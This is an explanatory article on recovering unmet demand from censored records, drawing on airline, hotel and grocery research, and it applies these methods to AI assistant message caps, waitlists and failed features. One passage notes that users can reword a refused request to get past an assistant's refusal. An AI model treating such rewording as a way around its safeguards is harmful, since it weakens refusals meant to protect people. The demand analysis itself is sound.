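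Even the best methods recovered a smaller share of the missing demand when more of it was missing. With 228 seats, EM removed about 85% of the underestimate that came from taking bookings as demand. With 132 seats, it removed only 56%, and projection detruncation removed 67%. Most of the remaining error was in the cheapest of the five fare classes. In one set of simulations with 132 seats, the airline turned away about 55 of 81 requests for these tickets. The researchers argue that this error hardly matters to an airline, because the usual formula for reserving seats doesn't use a forecast for the cheapest class. An AI company whose free users have the tightest limits would need accurate estimates for those users if it wanted to know what all its users need.

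*A Comparison of Unconstraining Methods to Improve Revenue Management Systems* (Crystal, Ferguson and colleagues, 2007) added a method that uses when sales stopped. A hotel that fills its discounted rooms 30 days before arrival has probably turned away more people than one that fills them the day before. The method measures how quickly bookings came in while the rooms were available and projects that trend forward to the arrival date.

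In their main simulation, EM's average error in mean demand never exceeded 0.87%, even when 98% of the records had hit a limit. Their own method was off by up to 1.29%, and a simple averaging method by up to 4.35%. These figures make the task look easier than it is, because demand averaged 698 bookings and followed a Poisson distribution, so its standard deviation was only about 26. Even when limits affected 98% of the records, a hotel's uncorrected records would have captured about 92% of its demand. All the methods made much larger errors when the team repeated the simulation with an average of 19 bookings.

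They also used records from a hotel and casino that had taken unusual care to count everyone it turned away on 12 Friday nights. From these they generated 1,000 sets of bookings for each of four groups of guests, and simulated a manager who revised the room limits every ten weeks. When the simulation started with too few rooms reserved for the most valuable guests, a manager who ignored the turned-away customers stayed at 89% of the best possible revenue, while one who used EM eventually reached more than 99%. EM could not run at first because every record for the three most valuable groups had hit a limit, and the method needs at least one that hasn't. The researchers had to reserve 10% more rooms at a time until such a record appeared.

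Weatherford and Pölt used booking data from a major US airline to estimate that better methods could raise revenue by 2% to 12%. Crystal and colleagues describe this range as applying to full flights. They also cite Weatherford and Pölt for a gain of 0.5% to 1% from replacing one common method with a better one. Fiig, Weatherford and Wittman (2019), in *Can demand forecast accuracy be linked to airline revenue?*, acknowledge that earlier work had not conclusively proved that more accurate forecasts raise revenue.

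### Hourly records of empty shelves

Simulations don't show how well the methods work on real shoppers. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides sales records from Dingdong, a Chinese online grocer that delivers fresh food from small local warehouses. The data cover 863 products in 898 stores between March and June 2024, and show how much of each product a store sold every hour and whether it had any left. Daily totals would hide much of this detail. Under 2% of products were out of stock after the 6 a.m. delivery, but 26% were out of stock by 8 p.m.

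The team kept the recorded sales for hours when a product was in stock and estimated demand for the hours when it wasn't. Nobody knows how much customers would have bought during a stockout, so the team tested each method on hours when the product was in stock. They hid some of the sales in patterns that resembled real stockouts, used each method to estimate the hidden sales, and compared the estimates with what customers had bought.

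The best of seven methods, a neural network called TimesNet, had an hourly error equal to 27.62% of sales, but its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, so its total was 1.43% too high. Five of the other methods gave totals between 13% and 60% too low, and one gave a total 12% too high. Most of the methods missed a good part of the hidden demand, even though they were given the exact hours to fill.

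The researchers then used the completed records to forecast sales a week ahead. One model's forecasts were 7.37% too low when it was trained on raw sales, and 0.57% too high after a method called iTransformer had filled the gaps. The paper's claim of near-zero bias rests on the second figure. But in the test with hidden hours, iTransformer's own estimates were 21% too low. TimesNet, which did much better in that test, led to forecasts that were 2.58% too high. Errors at different stages can evidently cancel, so a nearly unbiased forecast is weak evidence that the missing demand was estimated correctly.

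For slow-selling products, however, the correction replaced a small bias with a larger one. Forecasts from raw sales were only 1.72% too low, but filling the gaps with TimesNet made them 7.78% too high.

The test with hidden hours is also limited because those hours came from times when the stock lasted, and demand may have been lower then than in a real stockout. Products at Dingdong sold out more often when discounts were deep, and frozen food sold out more often in hot weather. A method could therefore pass the test and still underestimate demand in the busiest hours.

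### Message caps, rate limits and waitlists

A message cap is the closest match to an empty shelf for AI assistants, because the provider knows how many messages it allowed and when it blocked the next one. Using retail methods on capped users is still only a proposal.

Suppose a provider gives 1,000 free users a daily cap of either 10 or 20 messages, chosen at random, and gets these results:

| | Cap of 10 | Cap of 20 |
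|---|---|---|
| Users who sent fewer than 10 messages | 300 (4 each on average) | 300 (4 each on average) |
| Users who sent 10 to 19 messages | not possible beyond 10 | 150 (14 each on average) |
| Users who reached the cap | 200 | 50 |
| Messages in the log | 3,200 | 4,300 |

With the higher cap, 200 users reached ten messages, and they sent 15.5 in total on average. Kaplan–Meier gives these users the weight of the 200 others who were stopped at ten. It therefore estimates that the stopped users wanted to send an average of at least 5.5 more messages each, or 1,100 altogether. Adding these to the 7,500 messages in the log puts demand at 8,600 or more. The true figure may be higher because 50 users reached the cap of 20.

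The random choice of cap is important. If paying subscribers had the higher cap, the estimate would probably be too high, because people who send many messages have more reason to subscribe. A provider that tightens its caps at busy times would have a similar problem, since the users it blocks then may want to send more messages than users on a quiet day.

A bakery that sells out of bread can't tell from its till whether anyone wanted more, but an assistant's log could record whether a user tried to send another message after reaching their limit. But these attempts are only a rough count of demand. Crystal and colleagues warn that hotels which count refused bookings may count the same guest several times, and a frustrated user may similarly press send five times for one question. Another user may see that they have no messages left and not try.

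The time at which a user reaches the cap could help too, as it did for hotel bookings, because someone who runs out at 10 a.m. has more of the day left than someone who runs out at 11 p.m. But people often use assistants in bursts. The applicant with the benefits form might send ten messages in 20 minutes and need only one more, while projecting her pace over the rest of the day would give hundreds. The hotel method also overestimated demand when most bookings came early, but by at most 3.4%.

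Caps may also change what people do before they reach them. Unlike a bakery customer, who has little reason to save up loaves, a user with ten messages may put three questions into one or save the last few messages for something important. A user who stops at eight may therefore have wanted twelve. The random caps offer a partial check on this. In the example, equal numbers of users stayed below ten messages under both caps, and they sent the same number on average. If users with the lower cap had sent fewer messages even when they were far from reaching it, the provider would know that its records of users who stayed below the cap understated demand.

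Rate limits, which restrict how many requests a user or program can make in a minute, often delay demand rather than eliminate it. Demand is lost only if the blocked request is never retried. A program that hits the limit usually tries again a little later, so counting both the blocked request and the successful one would count the same demand twice.

Waitlists contain less information about each person. They show how many people signed up, but everyone on the list has had a supply of zero, as with the shop that had no potatoes all day. Using Kaplan–Meier here means assuming that these people want as much as those who already have access. The people who joined first are probably the keenest, so this assumption may overestimate how much later ones would use. The list also omits people who saw a long wait and didn't sign up.

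Where the methods work, they estimate how many messages are missing but not what those messages would have been about. A developer could use that estimate to reweight the requests in the training data. The 200 users who were stopped at ten messages sent 2,000 and wanted to send at least 3,100, so each of their logged messages could count as 1.55. This assumes that the blocked messages would have resembled the earlier ones. The provider could test that assumption the way Wang, Gu and colleagues tested their estimates. It would take users with the higher cap, hide everything after their tenth message, and check whether the reweighted requests match the subjects these users went on to ask about.

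## What if people take a substitute when their first choice is unavailable?

A bakery customer who finds the oatmeal cookies gone may buy a chocolate chip cookie instead. Airline researchers call demand for an unavailable option "spill" and the part of it that moves to an option still on sale "recapture." Recapture is common. *Estimating Primary Demand for Substitutable Products from Sales Transaction Data* (Vulcano, van Ryzin and Ratliff, 2012) cites estimates of 15% to 55% for airline passengers and 45% across eight categories of goods in shops worldwide.

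Methods that treat each product separately can correct for spill (unmet demand for an unavailable product) but not for recapture (the part of that demand that shifts to substitutes). Conlon and Mortimer (2007) point out in *Demand Estimation Under Incomplete Product Availability* that a stockout hides demand for the missing product and inflates sales of its substitutes. A shop that judges popularity by sales will therefore underrate products that often sell out and overrate those that tend to stay in stock.

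### A form and a checklist

Suppose an assistant can help people with a benefits form by filling it in for them (option A) or giving them a checklist of what to write (option B). Each week, 100 people arrive wanting help. Both options are available in the first week, but A is unavailable in the second.

| | A: form | B: checklist | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, both on offer | 50 | 25 | 25 |
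| Week 2, only B on offer | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total in the log | 50 | 75 | not recorded |
| First-choice demand over both weeks | 100 | 50 | 50 |

First-choice demand is how many people would choose each option if every option were available. Twice as many people wanted A as wanted B, but the logged totals are 50 for A and 75 for B. A developer who used these totals to decide what to improve would work on B, the checklist.

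Airlines often estimate demand by dividing an option's sales by the fraction of time it was on offer. In an example from Vulcano and colleagues, a type of ticket gets 20 bookings while on sale for 10 days out of 30, so the airline estimates demand at 20 × 30/10, or 60. In our example, A was on offer half the time, so this method doubles its 50 users to 100, which is correct. But it leaves B at 75, for a total of 175, when only 150 people wanted either option. The extra 25 are people counted twice, once as missing demand for A and once as demand for B, the checklist they settled for.

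### A model of how people choose

To avoid the double counting, an analyst has to work out how many of B's users really wanted A. The log doesn't show this, so the analyst needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the multinomial logit model, which gives every option a weight. The probability that someone chooses an option is its weight divided by the total weight of everything available, including the outside option of leaving:

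P(j) = v<sub>j</sub> / (1 + sum of the weights of all options on offer)

The 1 is the weight of leaving, and it sets the scale for the other weights. In the example, A has weight 2 and B has weight 1. When both are available, the probabilities are 2/4 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/4 for leaving. Without A, they are 1/2 for B and 1/2 for leaving, which matches the second week. If people had to pick one of two replies and could not leave, the formula would be the Bradley–Terry model from reward modelling, with each weight equal to e to the power of the reply's score.

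The model relies on the strong assumption that the 50 people who wanted A in the second week split between taking the checklist and leaving in the same ratio as everyone else. That ratio is one to one here, so the model counts 25 as taking the checklist and 25 as leaving.

### How the algorithm recovers first choices

Vulcano and colleagues designed an algorithm that works backwards from sales to first-choice demand. It needs three inputs:

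- the sales of each option in each period;
- an availability record, which shows the options on offer in each period;
- the market share, meaning the fraction of arrivals who would choose one of the options if all of them were available.

In the example, the market share is 75%. This figure has to come from a source other than sales data, because a few keen visitors and many indifferent ones can produce the same sales. The algorithm doesn't need the number of arrivals as an input.

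The method is a form of EM, but it fills in people's first choices instead of the missing sales of a single product. With a market share of 75%, one person would leave for every three who would choose A or B. The algorithm first treats logged sales as first-choice demand, which gives 50 for A and 75 for B. The number who would leave anyway is then 125/3, or 41.7. Dividing 50 and 75 by 41.7 gives starting weights of 1.2 for A and 1.8 for B.

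The expectation step estimates how many people in each period had each option as their first choice. Nothing was missing in week 1, so the figures of 50 and 25 stand. In week 2, 50 people took B, and the algorithm estimates how many of them preferred it to A:

First choice B = 50 × (v<sub>B</sub> + 1) / (v<sub>A</sub> + v<sub>B</sub> + 1) = 50 × 2.8/4 = 35

It then estimates how many people wanted A, including those who left:

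First choice A = 50 × (v<sub>B</sub> + 1)/v<sub>B</sub> × v<sub>A</sub>/(v<sub>A</sub> + v<sub>B</sub> + 1) = 50 × 2.8/1.8 × 1.2/4 = 23.3

The first part of this calculation, 50 × 2.8/1.8, gives an estimate of 77.8 arrivals that week. The last fraction is the share of arrivals who would have chosen A, 30%.

The maximization step adds up the two weeks and recalculates the weights. A now has 50 + 23.3 = 73.3 and B has 25 + 35 = 60. A third of their sum is 44.4, so the new weights are 73.3/44.4 = 1.65 for A and 60/44.4 = 1.35 for B. A is already ahead after one round. The algorithm then repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

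| Round | First-choice demand for A | First-choice demand for B | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0 | 75.0 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 73.3 | 60.0 | 1.65 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 85.9 | 54.4 | 1.84 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 92.7 | 52.0 | 1.92 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 96.3 | 51.0 | 1.96 | 1.04 |
| Final | 100 | 50 | 2 | 1 |

With the final weights, the formulas for week 2 give 50 × 2/4 = 25 people who wanted B and 50 × 2/1 × 2/4 = 50 who wanted A. Adding the 25 who would have left anyway gives 100 arrivals, the correct total, which the algorithm was not given. The algorithm also estimates that a fraction 1/(v<sub>B</sub> + 1), or half, of the 50 people who wanted A left without help, so the lost demand is 25 people.

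If the developer entered the wrong market share, such as 60%, the algorithm would still find A twice as popular as B, but it would estimate first-choice demand at 110 for A and 55 for B.

### Tests on simulated and real sales

Vulcano and colleagues first tried the algorithm on simulated sales of five products over 15 periods, with an average of 50 arrivals per period. The most popular products became unavailable first. The table compares the algorithm with the shortcut of scaling up each product's sales based on how long it was on offer.

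| Product | Periods on offer | Sales | Scaled-up sales | Algorithm's estimate | True average demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50 | 188 | 208 | 224 |
| 2 | 6 | 72 | 180 | 166 | 157 |
| 3 | 9 | 64 | 107 | 81 | 90 |
| 4 | 12 | 64 | 80 | 48 | 45 |
| 5 | 15 | 26 | 26 | 11 | 11 |

The most popular product came fourth in sales. Scaling up put it back in first place but overestimated demand for the other four products, because their sales included people who had wanted something else. The shortcut's estimate for the least popular product was more than double the true figure. The algorithm's typical error was 9.4 units per product, compared with 26.9 for the shortcut. The algorithm estimated that 46% of first-choice demand was lost altogether, while substitutes recaptured 14%.

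In a larger simulation with ten products, 50 periods of data were enough to bring most errors in the weights below 10%. The team also gave the algorithm market shares that were 10% or 20% too high or too low. This distorted the weights but had a relatively small effect on estimated demand for the products. The simulated customers chose exactly as the logit model predicts, so these simulations show that the calculation works when people choose that way.

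The airline test used bookings for two daily flights on one route, covering the last week of sales before 11 Monday departures in early 2004. The data included 15 combinations of flight and fare, and the airline's market share was about 50%. The fitted model reproduced total bookings for each combination with a typical error of 6.3 bookings, compared with 21.9 for the shortcut and 15.0 for a method that projects sales trends forward. In the retail test, which covered six similar products over eight weeks, the typical errors were 1.9 units for the algorithm, 8.2 for the shortcut and 7.5 for the trend method.

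These comparisons used the same records the team had fitted the model to, because there were too few data to hold some back. They compared predicted sales with recorded sales, and nobody had counted the customers who left, so they can't show whether the estimates of lost demand were right. Those estimates were large; in the shop, they came to 69% of first-choice demand.

The airline estimates also depended on which flights the team treated as alternatives. If passengers were willing to take either flight, the airline lost 42% of first-choice demand. If each passenger would consider only one of them, it lost 33% on one flight and 86% on the other. Part of this difference comes from the market share, which the team set at 25% for each flight when it analysed them separately. An AI developer would also have to decide whether a checklist, a filled-in form and a general explanation of benefits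 are alternatives for the same person. That decision could change the estimate of missing demand more than the choice of algorithm would.

Still, companies use the method. Sabre, a travel technology company where one of the method's inventors worked, has run its own variation since 2008. Advice from that experience includes setting the market share no higher than 90%, even for a seller that dominates its market. A higher share implies that almost nobody leaves, so the algorithm can assign implausible numbers of people to the least popular options.

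### When nobody recorded what was available

The algorithm found the right answer in the example because its data recorded that A was out of order in the second week. Without that record, an analyst would assume both options were available throughout and conclude that the checklist was 50% more popular than the form. An assistant's log could easily lack this information, showing that a user received a checklist but not whether the assistant could have filled in the form at that moment.

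Shops' stock records are often wrong. In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, DeHoratius and Raman (2008) examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were inaccurate. Vulcano and colleagues warn that if a computer lists a product as in stock when the shelf is empty, the lack of sales looks like a lack of demand. A form-filling tool that appears in an assistant's list of features but keeps failing would have the same effect.

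Researchers have worked most on a milder version of this problem, in which the seller knows the stock at the start and end of each period but not when each product ran out. Vending machines are the standard example, because a worker counts the cans only when refilling the machine.

Suppose the form-filling tool, A, can complete only 50 forms a week. One week 200 people arrive, and the totals show 50 completed forms, 75 checklists and 75 people who left. If A has a weight of 2, it would have run out about halfway through the week, after the first 100 people took 50 forms and 25 checklists. The next 100 would have taken 50 checklists. But the totals fit equally well if A has a weight of only 2/3 and ran out at the very end of the week, or if A is so popular that the first 50 people all took it. Musalem, Olivares and colleagues (2010), in *Structural Estimation of the Effect of Out-of-Stocks*,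 describe the same ambiguity between an unpopular product that sells out late and a popular one that sells out early. They explain that it helps to have data from periods when the product didn't run out, and sales data for similar products that were available throughout.

An analyst with many weeks of data can look for the weights that make all the recorded totals most likely. The analyst has to consider every order in which people could have chosen, because the order determines what each person found available. The number of possible orders grows very quickly. *Demand Estimation with Unobserved Stockout Substitution* (Wang, Jiang and Chen, 2026) gives an example with only three products and eight customers in which 1,680 orders fit the same totals.

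Earlier methods reduced the work, but each had limits. Anupindi, Dada and Gupta (1998), in *Estimation of Consumer Demand with Stock-out Based Substitution*, studied drinks machines in a Midwestern US city. They showed that the estimates are simple when the seller knows the stockout times, and they used EM to fill in those times when the seller doesn't know them. But their calculations allowed for at most two products selling out in a period. They also assumed that a customer tries one substitute and gives up if that is missing too. Without such a restriction, their approach needs separate sales rates for every combination of available products, and a machine with eight drinks has 255 combinations.

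Conlon and Mortimer used a choice model to reduce the number of unknowns, and tested it on snack machines at Arizona State University. Their later version (2008) used wireless stock records sent every four hours by 54 machines. Correcting for stockouts significantly increased the estimated effect of empty slots on profit. However, Wang, Jiang and Chen report that direct calculation with this method is feasible only for up to three stockouts per period.

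Shao and Kleywegt (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Discrete Choice Model and Arrival Rate*, argue that Conlon and Mortimer's formulation is also incorrect because it fixes the total sales of the other products before a stockout, then treats each product's sales as independent. If there is only one other product, its sales must equal that total, so they can't vary independently. Shao and Kleywegt's method works with any choice model and any number of stockouts, but it has to list or sample the possible sequences of stockouts.

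Musalem and colleagues sample whole sequences of customers. Their program starts with any sequence that fits the totals and swaps the choices of two customers. It then keeps or rejects the swap at random, with a probability that depends on how likely the sequence is with and without the swap. After many swaps, it has a representative collection of possible sequences. The method can handle many stockouts and lets customers differ in their tastes, but it needs the number of customers in each period, including those who bought nothing. It is also slow, and in tests by Wang, Jiang and Chen, a method of this type took several minutes with only ten products.

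### Replacing the list of orders with one integral

Wang, Jiang and Chen found a way to calculate the exact probability of the totals under the logit model without listing or sampling any orders. For example, suppose the tool can complete only one more form, checklists are unlimited, and three people arrive. At the end, one has taken the form, one has taken a checklist and one has left. The weights are 2, 1 and 1, as before.

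There are six possible orders, two for each position of the person who took the form:

- If that person came first, each order has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.
- If that person came second, each order has a probability of 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16.
- If that person came last, each order has a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/32.

Adding up all six gives 2/8 + 2/16 + 2/32 = 7/16.

The new method replaces the queue of people with imaginary clocks, one for each option and one for leaving. Each clock rings at random, at an average rate equal to the option's weight, and each ring stands for one person making that choice. Once option A runs out, the method ignores further rings from A's clock. The other clocks continue at the same rates, so the relative chances of the remaining options stay the same, as the logit model requires.

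The advantage is that the clocks are independent. By time τ, the probability that B's clock has rung exactly once is τe<sup>−τ</sup>, and the probability for leaving is the same. A's clock must have rung at least once, which has a probability of 1 − e<sup>−2τ</sup>. Multiplying the three gives the probability that the totals are right at time τ, and integrating over all times gives:

2 × ∫ τe<sup>−τ</sup> × τe<sup>−τ</sup> × (1 − e<sup>−2τ</sup>) dτ = 2 × (1/4 − 1/32) = 7/16

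The clocks for B and for leaving ring at a combined rate of 2, so the totals stay at these values for half a unit of time on average. The integral alone would therefore give only half the probability, so we multiply it by 2.

Each additional product adds a factor inside the integral, but each period still requires only one integral. On simulated data, the method estimated weights for 2,000 products from 2,000 periods in under ten minutes. In smaller tests, where half the products sold out in each period and the number of arrivals was known, its typical error in a product's weight was about 3% to 6%. Ignoring the stockouts led to errors of 26% to 30%.

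The errors were much larger when the method also had to estimate the number of arrivals. With ten products, 200 periods and a quarter of the products selling out, the typical error rose from 6% to 39%. More data reduced the error to about 2% in the largest test with the same stockout rate. As in the simulations by Vulcano and colleagues, the customers in these tests followed the logit model exactly.

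Wang, Jiang and Chen also assume accurate stock counts at the start and end of each period, so their method is a poor fit for most gaps in an assistant's log. A software fault or a refusal has no starting stock to run down, and the log doesn't record whether the assistant could have done what the user asked. The method could apply to a feature with a fixed weekly allowance, which acts as the starting stock. But a provider with time-stamped logs can look up when the allowance ran out, so the method would mainly help outside researchers who have only weekly totals.

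A developer could rebuild some of that information by running a sample of old requests through the version of the assistant in use at the time, though nobody appears to have tested this. Because the same model can refuse a prompt once and accept it the next time, the result would be a success rate rather than a yes or no. Vulcano and colleagues have a workaround for options that are available only part of the time. If a product was on sale for 60% of a period and sold three units, they split the period into five and treat the product as available in three of these, with one sale in each, and unavailable in the other two.

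Even a perfect record leaves some bias. Wang, Jiang and Chen cite work by Liu, Rusmevichientong and Wang, who showed that standard estimates of the logit model are biased when purchases determine when products run out. Leaving out the purchases that made a product run out removes the bias.

### Do lost users divide in proportion to popularity?

All the logit calculations assume that when an option disappears, its users divide among the remaining options, including leaving, in proportion to those options' weights. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The assumption works reasonably well for similar products, such as brands of ground coffee, but can fail badly when some options are closer substitutes than others. Vulcano and colleagues give the example of a full 7 a.m. flight, where many people who wanted a seat would not accept a 7 p.m. flight, however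 popular it is with others.

The assumption would also fail if the assistant offered a short checklist and a long one, with weights of 0.5 each. If the long one stopped working, the logit model would predict that 57% of its users would switch to the form-filling tool, 29% would leave and only 14% would switch to the short checklist, but most would probably take the short checklist. The nested logit model extends this one by grouping similar options so that people can switch more readily within a group, but it needs more data. The integral also wouldn't work with it, because the integral depends on the remaining options keeping the same relative chances.

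In the original example, the logit model sends half of A's 50 disappointed users to the checklist. Suppose 40 of them take it, because they came for help with a form and a checklist is better than nothing. The log for the second week then shows 65 checklists. The algorithm would attribute the extra 15 to more people arriving, and would estimate 130 arrivals, of whom 65 wanted A. If instead only 5 accept the checklist and the rest go to a rival assistant that can fill in forms, the log shows 30 checklists. The algorithm would then estimate 60 arrivals, of whom 30 wanted A. It therefore underestimates demand for A more when A's users are less willing to accept a substitute.

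A provider could check the assumption by switching A off for a random group of users. If the logit model is right, the ratio of checklists to departures should be the same with and without A. Departures are difficult to count, but if two or more options remain, the provider can compare their shares in the log. If the long checklist gains proportionally much more than the short one when A is removed, the model is wrong.

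### People who rephrase, split up or simplify a request

The logit model describes someone who looks at the available options and picks one. This suits a shopper in front of a shelf better than an AI assistant user, who usually doesn't see a list of what the assistant can do and finds out by asking. When a request fails, the user may ask again in a different form.

Some people reword a refused request and get what they wanted, which they couldn't do if a product had sold out. For example, an assistant that refuses to "complete an official document" may agree to "suggest answers for each box". Treating the refusal as spilled demand would then count the same want twice, as it would for a rate-limited request that goes through on a second try. To avoid this, the analyst would have to group requests by what the person was trying to do.

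Others split the task up, so an applicant who can't get the whole form filled in may paste in one question at a time. Suppose the 25 people who settled for the checklist in week 2 each paste in four questions separately instead, and the log counts each answer as a use of B. The log would then show 125 uses of B instead of 50. The algorithm would treat these as 125 people and estimate that 250 people had arrived, 125 of whom wanted A, when the true numbers were 100 and 50. Counting people instead of requests would fix this example, but not a case in which one person wants several unrelated things.

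Asking for something simpler is closest to what retailers mean by substitution. The applicant gives up on having the form filled in and asks for a checklist, or only for the meaning of question 12. Vulcano and colleagues mention another type of model that fits this behaviour better than the logit. In it, people first choose from all options, available or not. If their choice is unavailable, they accept a particular substitute with some fixed probability.

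Assistant logs are more useful than shop records here because they can contain both the failed request and the next one. If 50 people ask for the form and 25 of them then ask for a checklist, the provider can calculate recapture as 50% directly from the log, without assuming that people divide among the remaining options in proportion to popularity. The other 25 may have left for good, found help elsewhere or come back later from another account, and the log won't show which.

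The count also depends on people first asking for what they most want, but regular users learn what an assistant can't do. Suppose that 20 of the 50 people who want the form filled in already know that the tool is broken and ask for a checklist straight away. The log would show 30 people asking first for the form and 45 for the checklist, when 50 actually wanted the form and 25 wanted the checklist. As the tool stays broken, more people will learn not to ask for the form, and the checklist will seem more popular.

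## When can missing demand not be recovered, and what extra data would help?

The 75% market share in the form-and-checklist example had to come from outside the log, and a longer log would not have supplied it. Statisticians call a quantity identified if enough data would determine its value. The number of people who leave without help is often not identified, and neither is demand above the largest quantity a seller has ever offered.

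### Many weak wants or fewer strong ones

In that example, 100 people arrived each week, and the weights were 2 for the form (A), 1 for the checklist (B) and 1 for leaving. Now suppose the weights of A and B are half as large, but 125 people arrive in the first week and 150 in the second.

| | Weights of 2 and 1 | Weights of 1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 arrivals | 100 | 125 |
| Took the form (A) | 100 × 2/4 = 50 | 125 × 1/2.5 = 50 |
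| Took the checklist (B) | 100 × 1/4 = 25 | 125 × 0.5/2.5 = 25 |
| Left | 25 | 50 |
| Week 2 arrivals, only B on offer | 100 | 150 |
| Took the checklist (B) | 100 × 1/2 = 50 | 150 × 0.5/1.5 = 50 |
| Left | 50 | 100 |

The log is the same in both cases. They differ only in how many people left, 75 or 150, and nobody recorded that.

Vulcano and colleagues show that the same thing happens with any change of scale. If an analyst multiplies the weight of every option except leaving by a positive number α, the log stays the same as long as the arrivals in each period change as follows:

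new arrivals = old arrivals × (αV + 1) / (α(V + 1))

Here V is the total original weight of the options on offer in that period, which is 3 in the first week and 1 in the second. With α = 1/2, arrivals rise by a factor of 1.25 in the first week and 1.5 in the second, as in the table. The recorded choices are equally likely under every value of α, so searching for the best fit can't identify the right one. More weeks of data don't help, because each new week adds another unknown number of arrivals.

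How much this matters depends on the question. The number of people who left is 75/α in this example, so it could be close to zero or in the millions. First-choice demand for A varies much less. It is 100 with the original weights and 110 with the halved ones, and it stays between 83 and 150 for any value of α. A also remains exactly twice as popular as B. A developer therefore doesn't need an outside figure to choose between improving the form and improving the checklist, provided that the logit model holds, but does need one to estimate how many people went without help.

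### What settles the scale

A market share determines the scale because it fixes the total weight of the options relative to leaving. If the share is 75%, the weights of A and B must add up to 3, and only the original weights do.

An assistant's market is harder to define than an airline's, which may know its share of the passengers on a route. The 75% might describe people who had already decided to try a chatbot. Suppose the developer instead counts everyone who had a benefits form to fill in that week, and a survey finds that only 25% of them would use the assistant for it. The weights must then add to 1/3, so α is 1/9. The number of people who left rises from 75 to 675, while first-choice demand for A rises only from 100 to 133. Both results can be right because they concern different groups of people.

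The analyst can also settle the scale by assuming that equal numbers of people arrive each week. When A disappears, some of its users switch to B, and the size of the jump in B's use indicates how many people normally leave. With the halved weights and 125 people each week, about 42 would take the checklist in the second week, but the log shows 50, which fits only weights of 2 and 1.

Wang, Jiang and Chen prove a general version of this. They assume that arrivals follow a Poisson distribution with the same average in every period, and that customers choose according to the logit model. If at least two products start each period in stock, the pattern of final sales over many periods identifies both the average number of arrivals and the weight of every product. The seller doesn't need to know when anything sold out, and can even start every period with the same stock.

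The proof is simplest when the seller starts with at least two units of each product. The chance that a period ends with no sales determines how fast customers buy before anything runs out. The chance that the only sale is one unit of a given product then determines that product's share of those purchases. With those rates fixed, average total sales are lower when more customers tend to leave without buying, because fewer switch when a product runs out.

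With a single product, there is no substitute whose sales could rise when it sells out. Average demand of 50 units could mean that half of 100 arriving customers want to buy, or a quarter of 200, and the seller can't tell which from sales alone.

Even when the number of arrivals is identified, estimates can be poor. In Wang, Jiang and Chen's simulations with unknown arrivals, the typical error was 39% when a quarter of the products sold out in each period and 19% when half did. More stockouts helped because each one gives some information about where disappointed customers go.

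Assuming equal arrivals is also risky. Suppose the original weights are correct, but 110 people arrive in the second week because a deadline for the benefit is near. The log then shows 55 checklists. An analyst who assumes equal arrivals will calculate weights of 3 and 1.5, with about 92 arrivals each week, and conclude that 53 people left, although 80 actually did. The analyst can't detect the error from the log because the wrong numbers fit it exactly.

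*Bayesian Inference of Arrival Rate and Substitution Behavior from Sales Transaction Data* studies a bakery whose customers arrive in waves, at lunchtime and between classes. The paper calls it "a serious disadvantage" of the logit model that the weight of leaving without buying is not identifiable when the arrival pattern is also unknown. In its alternative model, customers start with a first choice and try at most one substitute. Because this model doesn't count people who would buy nothing even from full shelves, it has no weight for that choice.

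That is sensible for a baker who wants to know what empty shelves cost her. The developer of an AI assistant has more reason to care about people who would leave even when everything works, since they may want something the assistant doesn't offer. The model also needs some limit on how much arrivals vary from week to week. Without one, the 50 checklists in the second week of our example could have come from 50 people who all accepted whatever was available, or from 150 people of whom only those who wanted a checklist took one.

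Assistants are unlikely to have steady arrivals, because launches, school holidays and news stories change how many people use them. A developer could instead withhold option A from a randomly chosen half of users during a single week. Both halves would have about the same number of arrivals, whatever else happened that week. This would determine the scale for existing users if the logit model is right, but it would not measure demand among people who never open the assistant.

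### The newsvendor problem

Records can also fail because the seller never had enough stock to see how high demand goes. Researchers study this with the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must decide how many newspapers to buy before knowing how many people will want one. Each unsold paper costs the seller h, and each customer turned away costs u. One more paper is worth buying as long as the chance of selling it, multiplied by u, is greater than the chance of being left with it, multiplied by h. The best stock is therefore the smallest number that covers demand on a fraction ρ of days, where

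ρ = u / (u + h)

If a baker loses 9 for every customer she turns away and 1 for every unsold loaf, ρ is 0.9, so she should bake enough to meet demand on 90% of days.

Suppose she has never baked more than 70 loaves. On the days she baked 70, she had some left 70% of the time and sold out the other 30%. She can estimate from her records how often demand is below 40 or 60, but on the sold-out days it could have been 70 or 700. She wants to bake enough to meet demand on 90% of days, but she knows the full demand on only 70% of them, so she can't work out that number from her records.

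Hssaine and Sinclair (2024), in *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem*, work out when this matters. Let b be the largest stock a seller has ever held, which they call the observable boundary, and let F be the chance that demand is below b. If F is at least ρ, a seller with enough records can find the best stock level, even though she never sees how far demand goes above b. If F is less than ρ, no method can guarantee finding it, however many records she has, except in one special case.

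They measure the damage by regret, which is how much more a seller spends on average than someone who knew the true pattern of demand. They take the worst case over every pattern that matches the true one below the boundary. The seller must also know some maximum M that the best stock level cannot exceed. If F is less than ρ, the worst-case regret cannot fall below

h × w × (M − b), where w = (ρ − F) / (1 − F)

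The order that achieves this minimum is b + w × (M − b).

Suppose the baker is sure she never needs more than 100 loaves. With F at 0.7 and ρ at 0.9, w is 2/3, so she should bake 70 + 2/3 × 30 = 90 loaves. Her worst-case regret is 20 a day.

To see why, suppose demand on every busy day is exactly 70. She should then bake 70 loaves, and baking 90 wastes 20 more every day. If demand on those days is 100 instead, she should bake 100. Baking 90 leaves her 10 loaves short on 30% of days, which costs her an average of 27 a day, but she saves an average of 7 a day by having 10 fewer unsold loaves on the other 70%. She is again 20 a day worse off. Baking more than 90 would increase the loss in the first case, and baking less would increase it in the second. Another ten years of records from baking 70 loaves a day would not change this.

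M matters a lot, and it has to come from outside the sales records. If the baker could rule out only demand of 1,000 loaves or more, she would bake about 690 under the formula and accept a worst-case regret of 620 a day, and with no maximum the regret would have no limit.

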